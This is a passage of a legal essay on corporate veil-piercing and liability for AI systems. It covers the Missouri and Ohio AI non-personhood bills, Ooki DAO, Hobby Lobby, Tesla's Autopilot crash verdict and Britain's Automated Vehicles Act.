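A company is a legal person distinct from its owners. It owns property and owes debts in its own name, and if it can't pay them, its shareholders normally lose only what they invested. Courts apply this rule of separate legal personality strictly. In 1892 Aron Salomon, a London bootmaker, sold his business to a company in which he held all but six of the 20,007 shares. The company soon failed, and two courts held Salomon liable for its debts. The House of Lords reversed them in 1896 because the company was a different legal person from Salomon, even though he ran it and owned nearly all of it.

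Limited liability lets people invest without risking their homes, and many creditors can protect themselves against it. A bank, for example, can charge more interest or ask the owner for a personal guarantee. Somebody who eats bad fish can't negotiate such terms beforehand, so the rule is hardest to defend when a company's creditors are people it has injured. In 1991 the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed making shareholders liable for such injuries in proportion to their holdings, but legislatures have shown little interest.

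#### The American alter ego test

Most American courts will pierce the veil if two things are true. The company and its owner must have such a unity of interest and ownership that they are not really separate, and keeping them separate must lead to fraud or injustice. To decide whether there is unity of interest, courts look for facts such as these:

- The owner pays personal bills from the company's account, or moves money between companies at will.
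- The company keeps no proper records and holds no real board meetings.
- The company never had enough money or insurance for the risks of its business.
- The owner takes the profits out as fast as they come in.

Gerald Marchese ran several companies from one office and used their money to pay his alimony and his pet's medical bills. One company, Pepper Source, failed to pay the shipping line Sea-Land about $87,000 for carrying peppers. In 1991 a US federal appeals court found an obvious unity of interest between Marchese and his companies, which is half of the test for veil-piercing. It sent the case back on the other half, injustice, because an unpaid bill is not enough by itself. If it were, every creditor who sued would pass that half. Sea-Land later won with evidence that Marchese had emptied the company while promising that it would pay.

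Courts disagree about how much a company's lack of money should count in deciding whether its owners are liable. In a 1966 New York case, the owner of a taxi fleet had divided it among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum $10,000 of insurance. A pedestrian badly injured by one of the cabs sued him personally. New York's highest court held that this arrangement alone did not make the owner liable, and that the legislature should raise the minimum if it was too low. California's Supreme Court had been more willing to hold owners liable in a 1961 case about a girl who drowned in a pool run by a company with no real assets. It wrote that people who underfund a company and actively take part in running it can be personally liable as its alter egos.

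In 1991 Robert Thompson, a law professor, studied about 1,600 American decisions and found that courts pierced the veil in roughly 40 per cent of them, but never against the shareholders of a publicly traded company. The doctrine threatens parent companies and founders of small firms, but not small shareholders in a company like Google.

#### The English rule

English law is much narrower. *Prest v Petrodel* (2013) arose from the divorce of Michael Prest, an oil trader whose companies owned several London houses that his wife wanted as part of her settlement. Lord Sumption, in the UK Supreme Court, wrote that a court may pierce the veil only when a person uses a company he controls to deliberately evade an existing legal obligation or frustrate its enforcement. For example, a man might agree to sell his house, change his mind, and transfer it to his own company so that the buyer can't have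 it.

Prest had put the houses into the companies long before the marriage broke down, so he was not evading an obligation to his wife. She got the houses anyway, because the companies held them on trust for him. Some of the other judges would not say that Lord Sumption's rule covered every case, but English courts have rarely gone beyond it.

### Why an AI system has no veil

Veil-piercing removes the separation between two legal persons. An AI system is not a legal person, so there is no veil between it and the company that runs it. Air Canada's chatbot, for example, had no shareholders, bank account or debts of its own. The tribunal could hold the airline responsible without making an exception because it was dealing with one company and its website.

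A plaintiff who calls a chatbot the "alter ego" of its maker may even concede a point, since the phrase implies that the chatbot would otherwise be separate from the maker. Veil-piercing would become relevant if a legislature created the AI corporations that some scholars propose. Until then, it can apply to AI only where an ordinary company stands between the victim and the owners' money.

### A subsidiary with $50,000

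Suppose Varnholt moves its refrigeration business into a new, wholly owned subsidiary, Varnholt Cold, which employs the engineers, signs the customers and runs the agent. Each year Varnholt charges Varnholt Cold a fee for using the Varnholt name and for "management services". Varnholt's finance director sets the fee so that the subsidiary keeps $50,000. An unrelated company would pay $600,000 for the same name and services.

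| One year at Varnholt Cold | With the fee Varnholt charges | With a market fee |
|---|---|---|
| **Income from customers** | $3,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
| **Running costs** | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| **Fee to Varnholt** | $2,550,000 | $600,000 |
| **Money left** | $50,000 | $2,000,000 |

The agent switches off the compressors in the subsidiary's first year, and the forty diners win a $1 million judgment against Varnholt Cold, or $25,000 each. The subsidiary has only its $50,000 and a $100,000 insurance policy, so each diner gets $3,750. They lose the remaining $850,000 unless they can collect it from the parent.

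An American court would have good grounds to let them. The finance director moved the subsidiary's money wherever Varnholt wanted it, which shows unity of interest. The injustice is that Varnholt took $1.95 million more than a fair fee from a business that could hurt people, and left almost nothing to compensate anyone it hurt. Sole ownership and a few shared directors would not be enough on their own, because most subsidiaries have both.

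Insurance would change the result. In 1992 a federal appeals court, applying Missouri law, refused to make a parent company pay for a crash caused by its trucking subsidiary's driver. The subsidiary had little money of its own but had bought $11 million of liability insurance, most of it from an insurer that later went bankrupt. The judges thought insurance shows financial responsibility at least as well as a healthy balance sheet does. If Varnholt Cold had a $2 million policy, the diners would recover everything and have no reason to sue the parent.

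The test depends on how the parent treated the subsidiary's money and management, so it makes no difference here whether Varnholt has called its agent a tool or an autonomous system. That treatment is also easier to prove, using bank records, than why the agent did what it did.

#### Ways round the veil

The diners could try to recover part of the $1.95 million without piercing the corporate veil. American law lets creditors recover money that a company paid out without getting fair value in return, if that left it unable to pay its debts. People whose claims arose after the payment can sometimes use the rule too.

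They could also sue Varnholt for its own carelessness. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a pollution case, the Supreme Court said that a parent company is directly liable under the federal clean-up law if it ran the polluting factory itself. Running the subsidiary is not enough, since parents normally do that. The same distinction applies to an AI agent. If Varnholt's own safety director decided that the agent could run without a temperature limit, the diners can sue Varnholt over that decision, however well it funded Varnholt Cold.

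In England, the diners' best route would be to argue that Varnholt itself owed them a duty of care. Varnholt owed them nothing when it set up the subsidiary, so it was not evading an existing obligation and *Prest* would not help them. But in 2019 the UK Supreme Court let about 1,800 Zambian villagers pursue a claim against Vedanta, the British parent of a mining company that had allegedly poisoned their water. A parent can owe a duty if it takes over or supervises the dangerous activity, or tells the public that it does.

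### What Missouri and Ohio proposed

Missouri's first bill was the Missouri General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1462*, from February 2025. Ohio's followed that September, in the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*. Much of the wording is identical. Both would declare AI systems non-sentient and deny them legal personality. An AI system could not own property, marry, or serve as a company's director or manager. Each bill also has a clause on veil-piercing, with nearly the same three conditions:

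- **Underfunding:** somebody deliberately gave an AI-related company too little money, to avoid paying damages.
- **Concealment:** somebody used a corporate structure to "misrepresent, obscure, or deflect" liability for harm from AI.
- **Control:** a parent or "key stakeholder" directly controlled how the AI was developed, deployed or made safe, while trying to hide behind layers of companies.

Varnholt's fee would be strong evidence of underfunding, but the diners would also have to prove the motive behind it. For example, a start-up that has only $50,000 because nobody will invest more has not underfunded itself to evade anything.

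#### Blaming the AI

Under HB 1462, an AI system cannot bear fault, and any attempt "to shift blame solely onto an AI system" is void. This rule is close to California's AB 316. A jury could hardly assign a share of the fault to something that cannot bear any, so the word "solely" probably does not let a company put 90 per cent of the blame on its software.

Ohio's clause instead voids "any attempt to hold an AI system liable". It doesn't cover a company that argues nobody is liable because the AI caused the harm, since that company isn't trying to hold the AI liable. According to *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (Evans, 2025), the bill's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, wants courts to blame the human and "not some machine that somebody hid behind". For that, the bill relies on another section, which makes "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI" responsible for harm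 from AI.

That section suits some companies. Developers would pay only if a defect caused the harm, and a customer's misuse would not count against them without proof of negligence or a design defect. Claggett told Evans that "we're not gonna blame them for somebody misusing their software", and xAI takes the same view of Grok. Under both bills, however, the property an AI system generates goes to whoever is responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. A developer could therefore claim its agent's earnings while the customer pays for the damage the agent causes.

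The definition of "owner" partly undoes this, probably by accident. It includes anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates" or has authority over an AI system, which covers developers and any parent company that controls its subsidiary's agent. The diners could therefore argue that the parent is responsible without piercing the corporate veil.

Both bills define "emergent properties" as unexpected behaviours that nobody programmed. This is the closest either comes to naming what the autonomy defence relies on, but the Ohio bill never uses the term again, as *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025) notes, and neither does Missouri's HB 1462.

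### "May pierce" and "no liability unless"

Under the Missouri bill, courts "may pierce the corporate veil" if an AI system causes significant harm and one of the three conditions holds. Under the Ohio bill, owners are not liable under the veil-piercing doctrine for violations of the bill "unless" the person suing proves one of those conditions. This wording makes veil-piercing available more widely than under existing law in Missouri and more narrowly in Ohio.

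Missouri's courts normally pierce the veil only if the owner completely controlled the company's finances, policy and business practice, used that control to commit fraud or another wrong, and thereby caused the plaintiff's loss. HB 1462 would drop much of this test. Its underfunding condition does not mention control, and its control condition covers decisions about the AI, which a parent can make without dominating the rest of the business.

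The clause also doesn't require the person who pays to be the one who misbehaved, and it leaves "key stakeholders" undefined. A later bill, the Missouri General Assembly's *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate Bill No. 1012*, defines a stakeholder as anyone "with a vested interest in the system". If an outside investor had owned 5 per cent of Varnholt Cold, the wording would let a court make that investor pay for what Varnholt did. A judge would probably refuse, since the clause says only that courts "may" pierce the veil, but the investor would depend on the judge's discretion.

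Ohio's existing test is strict. The Ohio Supreme Court held in 2008 that an owner is liable only if they used complete control of the company to commit fraud, an illegal act or "a similarly unlawful act", and that ordinary wrongs such as an insurer's bad faith do not qualify. HB 469 does not make meeting one of its conditions enough to win, so on its plain wording the diners would have to prove underfunding and also pass the existing test.

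A few plaintiffs could meet the existing test for veil-piercing and still fail under the bill. For example, the sole, direct owner of a well-funded AI company might use it to sell an agent with faked test results. He would have used his control for fraud, but he would not have underfunded the company, used its structure to hide liability, or built layers of companies, so HB 469 would rule out veil-piercing for violations of its provisions. This would matter little in practice, because people who commit fraud are personally liable for it anyway, but it is odd for a bill meant to stop people from hiding behind machines to protect owners at all.

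Strohacker, writing for Ohio's legislative research office, reads the clause even more broadly, as saying that parent companies "may only be held liable" if a condition is met. But the text limits only veil-piercing, so a parent company that was itself careless, or that counts as an "owner", would still be liable in the ordinary way.

Both bills also say that companies may not use the protections of corporate law "as a mechanism to evade responsibility for direct harm caused by AI systems". Read literally, that could abolish limited liability for harm from AI, since every shareholder who relies on it avoids paying. That reading would also make the three conditions pointless, so a court would probably look for real evasion, roughly as courts do under existing law.

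### What happened to the bills

None of the Missouri bills became law, and their veil-piercing clause did not survive long in either chamber.

| Bill | Blaming the AI | Reaching the owners | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Missouri HB 1462 (2025)** | Void if the company blames only the AI | Courts "may pierce" on any of three conditions | Died in May 2025 |
| **Missouri HB 1746 and HB 1769 (2026)** | The same | The same | A House committee rewrote them |
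| **The House committee's version** | The same | No veil-piercing clause | Died in May 2026 |
| **Missouri SB 1012, committee version (2026)** | Also bars blaming "autonomous or emergent behavior" alone | Courts "may pierce" on the same conditions | The Senate rewrote it |
| **Missouri SB 1012 as the Senate passed it** | Voids contracts that make only the AI responsible | General ban on using corporate law to evade responsibility | A House committee rejected it in May 2026 |
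| **Ohio HB 469 (2025)** | Void to hold an AI system liable | No veil-piercing unless a condition holds | Still in committee, unlikely to pass |

BillTrack50, a legislative tracker, lists HB 1462 as dead on 16 May 2025. Its sponsor, Representative Amato, tried again for 2026 with HB 1769. Representative Miller sponsored HB 1746, which the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746* describes as similar to the 2025 bill. A committee combined the two 2026 bills and dropped the veil-piercing clause. According to the House's *HCS HBs 1746 & 1769*, nobody spoke against the bills at the hearing, so the public record contains no explanation for dropping the clause.

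The combined bill, the Missouri General Assembly's *House Committee Substitute for House Bill Nos. 1746 & 1769*, was much more lenient toward companies. A company that followed standards based on the US standards agency's voluntary AI risk guidelines would have escaped punitive damages and criminal liability, even for gross negligence. The bill also provides that wrongdoing by the developer shall not "impute liability to the developer". The committee presumably meant "deployer" in one of those places, but as written the developer would not be liable for its own wrongdoing.

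Senator Joe Nicola's SB 1012 got furthest. The Senate passed it on 6 May 2026, but a House committee voted it down six days later, according to FastDemocracy's *Creates new provisions relating to artificial intelligence*. The Columbia Missourian reports that the committee's vote was unanimous and came after a business group had complained of drafting errors and filler. By then the bill also covered election advertisements and companion chatbots, so the vote is weak evidence of what legislators thought of veil-piercing.

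Federal politics mattered too. During the Senate debate, a Republican senator read aloud all of President Trump's executive order on state AI laws, and Nicola replied that "an executive order is not law" (St. Joseph Post (2026)). According to the legal website Ungovr, Missouri's broader AI bills failed partly because of pressure from the administration and fears of losing nearly $900 million in federal broadband money.

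Ohio's bill had three hearings in the autumn of 2025, the last on 13 November, and the Ohio House of Representatives' record, *House Bill 469*, lists none since. The bill will lapse if the legislature does not pass it by the end of December. In *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, Trau (2026) expects the legislature to pass no AI regulation this session.

### Personhood bans and the objections

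Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed the simpler part of these bills, which denies AI legal personality. Their laws also exclude animals and parts of the natural world, and seem to have been prompted at least as much by campaigns for the rights of rivers as by chatbots. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that a Kentucky legislator, Adrielle Camuel, is proposing a ban on AI personhood that would also stop people from using AI to shield themselves from criminal liability.

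A ban on AI personhood changes very little by itself, because AI systems are not legal persons anywhere in the United States. It would prevent courts from creating that status, but no court has shown any sign of doing so. Companies could still use the autonomy defence, which does not depend on personhood. A company can agree that its agent is mere software and still argue that the agent's behaviour was an unforeseeable cause of the harm.

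Industry groups object mainly to the other parts. TechNet told Ohio's legislators that the definition of AI could cover "any data-driven or rules-based software", and Cory Scott of Cleveland State University, who otherwise liked the bill, pointed out that it would include spellcheckers. They are right, since the definition includes anything that uses rules to simulate human-like problem solving. Scott also wanted an exemption for open-source developers. TechNet called the liability provisions "an existential risk" to developers, which is hard to reconcile with a bill that assigns most liability to owners and users.

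In *Missouri SB 1012, AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* (2026), the trade group NetChoice similarly argues that the bill would expose companies to unlimited damages for harm they could not foresee, especially by classing AI systems as products. But according to the Committee on Legislative Research's *Fiscal Note* (2026), the Senate had added that nothing in the act should "create or expand civil liability". That addition answers most of NetChoice's complaint, but it also makes the purpose of the bill's liability sections unclear.

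NetChoice also objects that companies would have no reason to invest in safety because they could not use ethical training as a defence. The bill provides only that a label such as "aligned" does not excuse harm. A company that had tested its system carefully could still show the tests to a jury.

#### An agent without an owner

*Open Letter to Ohio House Reps*, posted on the forum LessWrong, raises a more unusual objection to HB 469. Suppose somebody releases an AI agent anonymously, or releases one and then dies, and the agent keeps running on computers it rents with bitcoin. If the agent harmed people and offered to pay, nobody could sue it for the money, because the bill denies it legal personality and voids any attempt to hold it liable.

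A commenter replied that the bitcoin no more belongs to the agent than a suitcase of cash in a lake belongs to the lake. The letter writer answered that an agent can send the money, while a lake can't. That is true, but it doesn't show that a lawsuit would help. An agent can send the bitcoin without a judgment, and if it won't do that, it will ignore a judgment too, since no court can take bitcoin without the key.

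The commenter's comparison with a computer virus is more useful. Victims of an anonymous hacker's virus often recover nothing, and letting them sue the virus wouldn't help. HB 469 would leave such victims no better or worse off than they are now. An insurance fund might do more for them than any change to the agent's legal status.

### Ooki DAO: when the owners give up the company

Some people have tried to get rid of the owner. Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner founded bZeroX, a company whose software let people trade cryptocurrencies with borrowed money. US law required such a business to register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), but bZeroX had not. In August 2021 the founders transferred control of the software to a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, a group whose members hold digital tokens and vote on how to run it. The group later took the name Ooki DAO. According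 to the CFTC, one founder told members that regulators would find that the founders could do nothing, because "we've given it all to the community".

In September 2022 the CFTC settled with bZeroX and its founders for $250,000 and sued the DAO in federal court in California. The agency delivered the court papers through the help chat on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum. Cryptocurrency groups that were not parties to the case told Judge William Orrick that the DAO could not be sued. In December he ruled that the DAO was an unincorporated association, meaning a group of people with a common purpose who act under a common name, so the case was against the group and not its software.

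Nobody appeared for the DAO, so in June 2023 Judge Orrick entered a default judgment that fined it $643,542, banned it from trading and ordered its website shut down. He held that the DAO was a "person" under the commodities law, which expressly defines the term to include associations. The ruling carries less weight because nobody argued the other side to the end, and it did not decide whether each token holder must help pay.

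Orrick had no corporate veil to pierce, because the founders had moved the software from their company to the DAO, an unincorporated group. Such a move can hurt the group's members more than it helps them. Investors had lost about $1.7 million when a hacker stole from the same software. In March 2023, a different federal judge in California let them try to prove that the DAO was a general partnership, in which each partner can be liable for all of the business's debts.

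If Varnholt Cold handed its refrigeration agent to a club of warehouse owners who voted on its temperature targets, the diners could make the same argument against the club. The word "autonomous" in the club's name would not matter, because its members would still decide what the agent does.

The argument works only if there are people who can still make decisions about the system. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in New Orleans held that the Treasury could not impose sanctions on part of Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. That part was software that nobody, including its creators, could alter or switch off any longer. The court held that it was not "property" because nobody could own or control it. An AI agent that nobody could stop would raise the same difficulty, although a court could still judge the choice made by the person who released it.

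### Hobby Lobby and separation for debts only

The complaint about having it both ways also reached the Supreme Court, in *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014). The Green family owned Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft shops that then had more than 13,000 employees. They objected on religious grounds to a federal rule that the company's health insurance must cover certain contraceptives. The Court held, five to four, that a federal statute protecting religious exercise covered closely held companies like theirs.

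The Greens had chosen a corporation so that they would not be liable for its debts, and now they wanted its health plan to follow their religion. Forty-four professors of corporate and criminal law had argued in a brief that if the Greens were separate from the company for debts, they should also be separate from it for beliefs. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg took up this argument in dissent, asking why the separation should hold "only when it serves the interest of those who control the corporation".

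Justice Samuel Alito answered for the majority that the law gives companies rights to protect the people behind them. A company's protection against unlawful searches, for example, also protects the privacy of its owners and staff. Members of churches and charities do not lose their religious freedom when those organizations incorporate. Limited liability exists to encourage investment, and that purpose doesn't determine who can claim a religious exemption.

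Alito's answer rebuts the charge of contradiction, because "We do not owe this company's debts" and "this rule burdens our religion" answer different legal questions and can both be true. It does not really address Ginsburg's complaint that the owners get the benefit of both answers. Whether that is acceptable depends on who bears the cost. The majority thought the government could provide the contraceptives another way at no cost to the employees, but Ginsburg doubted it.

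An AI company that claims free-speech rights in its chatbot's answers but denies responsibility for them wants a similar combination, but its case is weaker. Hobby Lobby had its own money, so people it injured could sue it even if they could not hold its owners, the Greens, liable. If a court treated a chatbot as separate from its maker, people harmed by the chatbot would have nobody to sue.

Missouri's senators tried to address this in the version of SB 1012 they passed. Under that version, calling an AI system a non-person would create no presumption that its output is anyone's protected speech. This would have stopped a company from arguing that a chatbot's words must be the company's own speech because the chatbot has no rights in Missouri. But a state statute cannot reduce First Amendment protection, so the company could still have relied on the Constitution.

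## Fixing responsibility in advance: Tesla and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Courts use estoppel and veil-piercing after something has gone wrong, when a company already knows which description of its software would help it. A government can instead make the company choose a description before anyone uses the software, and Britain has passed a law that does this for self-driving cars. Tesla's history shows why a country might want such a law. For years the company sold driver-assistance software under names suggesting that the car drove itself, while warning drivers that they were still driving.

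### "Autopilot" and the small print

Tesla's Autopilot holds a car in its lane and keeps its distance from the car in front. A more expensive option, which Tesla called "Full Self-Driving Capability", can also make turns and respond to traffic lights. According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), from May 2021 Tesla's website described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". A 2016 Tesla video opened with a caption saying that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons.

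But to turn on Autopilot's steering for the first time, drivers had to accept a notice telling them to keep their hands on the wheel and stay responsible for the car. The owner's manual repeated this, and the car sounded an alert if it sensed no hands on the wheel for too long. Tesla also stated on its website that the features did not make the car autonomous.

The warnings match how engineers classify such systems. SAE International, a standards body, defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the software steers and controls the speed, but a person must watch the road throughout. At Level 3 the software drives by itself in certain conditions, and the person may look away but must take over when asked. At Level 4 nobody has to take over while the car stays within such conditions, and at Level 5 the software can drive in any conditions. Autopilot is a Level 2 system,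 and so was the Full Self-Driving software that California objected to.

Tesla therefore has a serious case. Its software needed a driver, Tesla told drivers so, and airline pilots also stay responsible while an autopilot is on. A driver who accepted the on-screen notice could hardly claim that Tesla had given them permission to stop watching the road.

Even so, Tesla came closer to contradicting itself than Air Canada or xAI did. "No action required" and "keep your hands on the wheel" are both factual claims about whether the person in the seat has anything to do, and they concern the same software in the same period. Tesla's best reply is that "designed to be able to" described what the software would eventually do, but few people shopping for a car would read it that way.

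### The crash in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. The crash killed her and severely injured him (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

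Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla for defective design and failure to warn. They argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and did too little to check that they were paying attention. McGee testified that he had expected the car to brake for an obstacle. According to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, told the jury that calling the system "Autopilot" at all showed that Tesla was willing to mislead people.

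Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025) reports that Tesla argued the crash was entirely McGee's fault because he was distracted. Tesla also said that no car made in 2019 would have prevented the crash. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of the speed. This is a strong point about causation, because a driver who presses the accelerator has taken over part of the driving.

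On 1 August 2025 the jury put 67 per cent of the blame on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs before the trial. The jury valued the losses at $129 million. Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share, so Tesla owed about $42.6 million: $19.5 million for Benavides's death and $23.1 million for Angulo's injuries. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla.

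The verdict does not show how much the name mattered. Jurors could have blamed Tesla for the missing safeguards and given the advertising no weight. The plaintiffs did not need estoppel, because they could use Tesla's choice of words as ordinary evidence.

In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. According to Insurance Journal (2026), she thought that the trial evidence was more than enough to support the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case still appears to be pending.

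In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation argues that a jury that mainly blamed the driver had no basis for punishing the carmaker. But a share of the blame does not measure how badly a company behaved, and a company that caused a third of a crash may still have been reckless. Whether Tesla was reckless, given its warnings, is a fair question for an appeal.

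A coalition led by the US Chamber of Commerce objects to a different part of the verdict. In its brief, described in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), the coalition argues that the law should not require carmakers to adopt safety features that are not yet standard in the industry. The old tugboat case about missing radios counts against that argument in general, because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a safety feature. Still, engineers get little guidance in advance if a jury decides years later which features a 2019 car should have had.

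Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has asked the court to enter judgment for Tesla or order a new trial. If the court does neither, they want it to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million and Tesla's total to roughly $170 million.

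### California's case over the names

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, could act against Tesla without waiting for a crash. In November 2023 it filed accusations alleging that the names and the "no action required" sentence were misleading because the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles. An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025, finishing a week before the Florida verdict. In November the judge found that Tesla had broken state law and proposed suspending its licences to manufacture and to sell cars in California for 30 days each.

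On 16 December the DMV adopted the findings but softened the penalty. It put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before the sales suspension began. Tesla had already renamed the other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". On 17 February 2026 the DMV announced, in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing and would face no suspension.

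Tesla complained in its defence that the DMV had known about the names for years, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). This resembles an estoppel argument against the regulator. American courts rarely accept such an argument against a government body enforcing a law to protect the public, because people would then lose that protection when the agency was slow to act.

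The regulator also had an easier task than the Tesla customers who are suing over the same promises. Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class* reports Tesla's argument that these customers cannot sue as a group because there is no proof that they all saw the statement on its website. The DMV only had to show that the advertising was misleading, regardless of who had read it.

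But the DMV's case was slow and dealt only with Tesla's wording. The decision came more than four years after Tesla began using the "no action required" sentence in May 2021, and it did not determine who is responsible when a supervised car crashes. California could make Tesla rename its product while the Florida court decided separately, from different evidence, who was to blame for a death.

### How the British Act works

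Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the Secretary of State for Transport decides whether a car counts as self-driving. The car's marketing, the driver's criminal liability and the maker's duties all depend on that decision.

#### The test

A car passes the self-driving test if its maker intends one of its features to let it travel autonomously and the car can do so safely and legally using that feature. Travelling "autonomously" means that the car's equipment is controlling it and no individual is monitoring the car or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". Autopilot would fail the second condition, because Tesla tells its drivers to be ready to intervene at any moment.

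The definition depends on what a person has to do while the software runs, not on how sophisticated the software is or how often its behavior surprises its makers. Tesla's website and its warnings contradicted each other on what the person had to do.

"Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard. The minister must judge this using a published statement of safety principles, which must aim for cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. "Legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. The test applies to particular places and conditions, so a car can pass on motorways and fail in town.

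The authorisation specifies the feature, where it may operate, and how it switches on and off. It also specifies whether someone, called the "user-in-charge", must be in the car to take over. A feature that needs no such person, as in a driverless taxi, is a "no-user-in-charge" feature.

#### The company that answers for the car

Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for making sure the car continues to meet the test. The company is listed in a public register and must be of good repute and good financial standing, which would rule out a subsidiary like Varnholt Cold with $50,000 in the bank.

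Where there is no user-in-charge, a licensed operator will also oversee the journey. According to the UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*, the operator handles tasks other than driving, such as keeping the vehicle roadworthy and responding to breakdowns.

If the car runs a red light while driving itself, the Act treats this as a "traffic infraction" by the car, meaning conduct that would have been an offence if a person had been in control. The minister can then fine the company, order it to fix the problem or compensate road users, or suspend the authorisation.

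The Act also deals with intention, the issue that makes hacking law so hard to apply to OpenAI's agents. When a regulator asks whether a human driver would have committed an offence, it must assume that nothing can be proved about that imaginary driver's state of mind, so it doesn't have to decide what the software meant to do. Running a red light still counts, because that offence requires no particular intention.

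A company that told the regulator one thing and a court another would risk prosecution. Giving the regulator false or misleading safety information is a crime unless the company took all reasonable precautions, and individuals who share the blame can go to prison for up to five years. The maximum rises to 14 years if accurate information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of incident and somebody then dies or is seriously hurt in one. If a similar law had covered refrigeration, Varnholt's false assurance to the food-safety inspector in May could have been an offence even before any fish thawed.

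#### The person in the driving seat

While the feature is on, the user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the car is driven. If the car speeds or hits a cyclist, they are not guilty of speeding or careless driving. They still have a driver's other duties, such as being fit and qualified to drive, and they can commit an offence by switching on the feature when the car is obviously in a dangerous state.

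The immunity does not cover unpaid tolls or a user's decision to leave the car parked illegally. It also does not protect someone who tampers with the equipment to make the feature work where it is not authorised.

#### Taking back control

A car may ask the user-in-charge to take over, which the Act calls a transition demand. The rules must ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that the process works like this:

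1. The car makes a demand that the person can perceive, even if they have a disability.
2. It goes on driving safely for long enough for the person to prepare and take control.
3. It gives another alert when the time runs out.
4. If the person has still not taken over, it deals with the situation safely, for example by stopping.

The immunity ends when the time runs out, even if the person has fallen asleep. But the person stays immune if the offence results from the car's failure to handle the missed handover as the rules require. Someone who takes over during an emergency the car created is also protected if they then drive as well as a careful and competent driver could.

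Without these rules, a company could have its software hand back control one second before every crash and then blame the driver. The length of the handover still matters a great deal, and the Act leaves it to later regulations.

#### Misleading marketing

The Act creates two marketing offences. The minister can reserve certain words and symbols for authorised cars, and a business that uses them to sell any other car commits a crime. The second offence is to market something in a way likely to confuse drivers about whether an unauthorised car can safely and legally drive itself. A court must assume that an unauthorised car cannot, so a company may not defend its slogan by trying to prove that its software is good enough.

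Prosecutors do not have to find a driver who was actually confused. Either offence carries up to two years in prison, and directors are liable if they consented to the offence or neglected to prevent it. A business has a defence to the confusion offence if it took all reasonable precautions, so Tesla could point to its warnings. Those warnings would help less if "no action required" appeared on the same website.

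### Who pays the victims

An older law, the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, requires a car's insurer to compensate anyone injured in an accident that the car causes while driving itself. The victim does not have to prove that the software was defective or that anybody was careless. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who was legally liable, such as the manufacturer. If nobody else was liable, the insurer bears the loss and presumably passes it on through premiums.

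Under the 2018 Act, a victim who was partly to blame, perhaps by stepping into the road without looking, receives less compensation. To work out the reduction, a court has to compare the victim's fault with somebody else's, but software has no legal fault. The Act therefore treats the car's behaviour as the insurer's fault, so no share of the blame is left with software that cannot pay.

The 2024 Act will make authorisation the trigger for this insurance too. One decision will then settle four questions:

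| | Authorised car, with the feature on | Car without authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| **Marketing** | The company may use the reserved terms | Suggesting that it can safely drive itself is a crime |
| **Offences from bad driving** | The user-in-charge is immune, and the regulator can penalise the company | The driver commits them |
| **Duty to drive safely** | The company must keep the car up to the test | The driver must watch the road |
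| **Paying an injured stranger** | The insurer, without proof of carelessness | The driver's insurer, if the driver was careless |

Under the Act, a carmaker can choose whether to seek authorisation for a car as self-driving, but it cannot market the car as self-driving while leaving the driver responsible for how it drives.

### The Florida crash under the Act

Suppose that the Key Largo crash had happened in Britain with the Act fully in force, and that the victims' losses were again $129 million (an English court would award much less).

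If Autopilot had no authorisation, McGee would count as the driver. He could be prosecuted for causing death by dangerous driving, and his insurer would have to pay the victims in full because he was careless. The insurer could ask a court to make Tesla contribute, and if the court agreed with the Florida jury, Tesla would owe the insurer about $42.6 million. Tesla would almost certainly not owe the $200 million in punitive damages, because English courts very rarely award them. Tesla could also be prosecuted over its advertising, whether or not it had influenced McGee.

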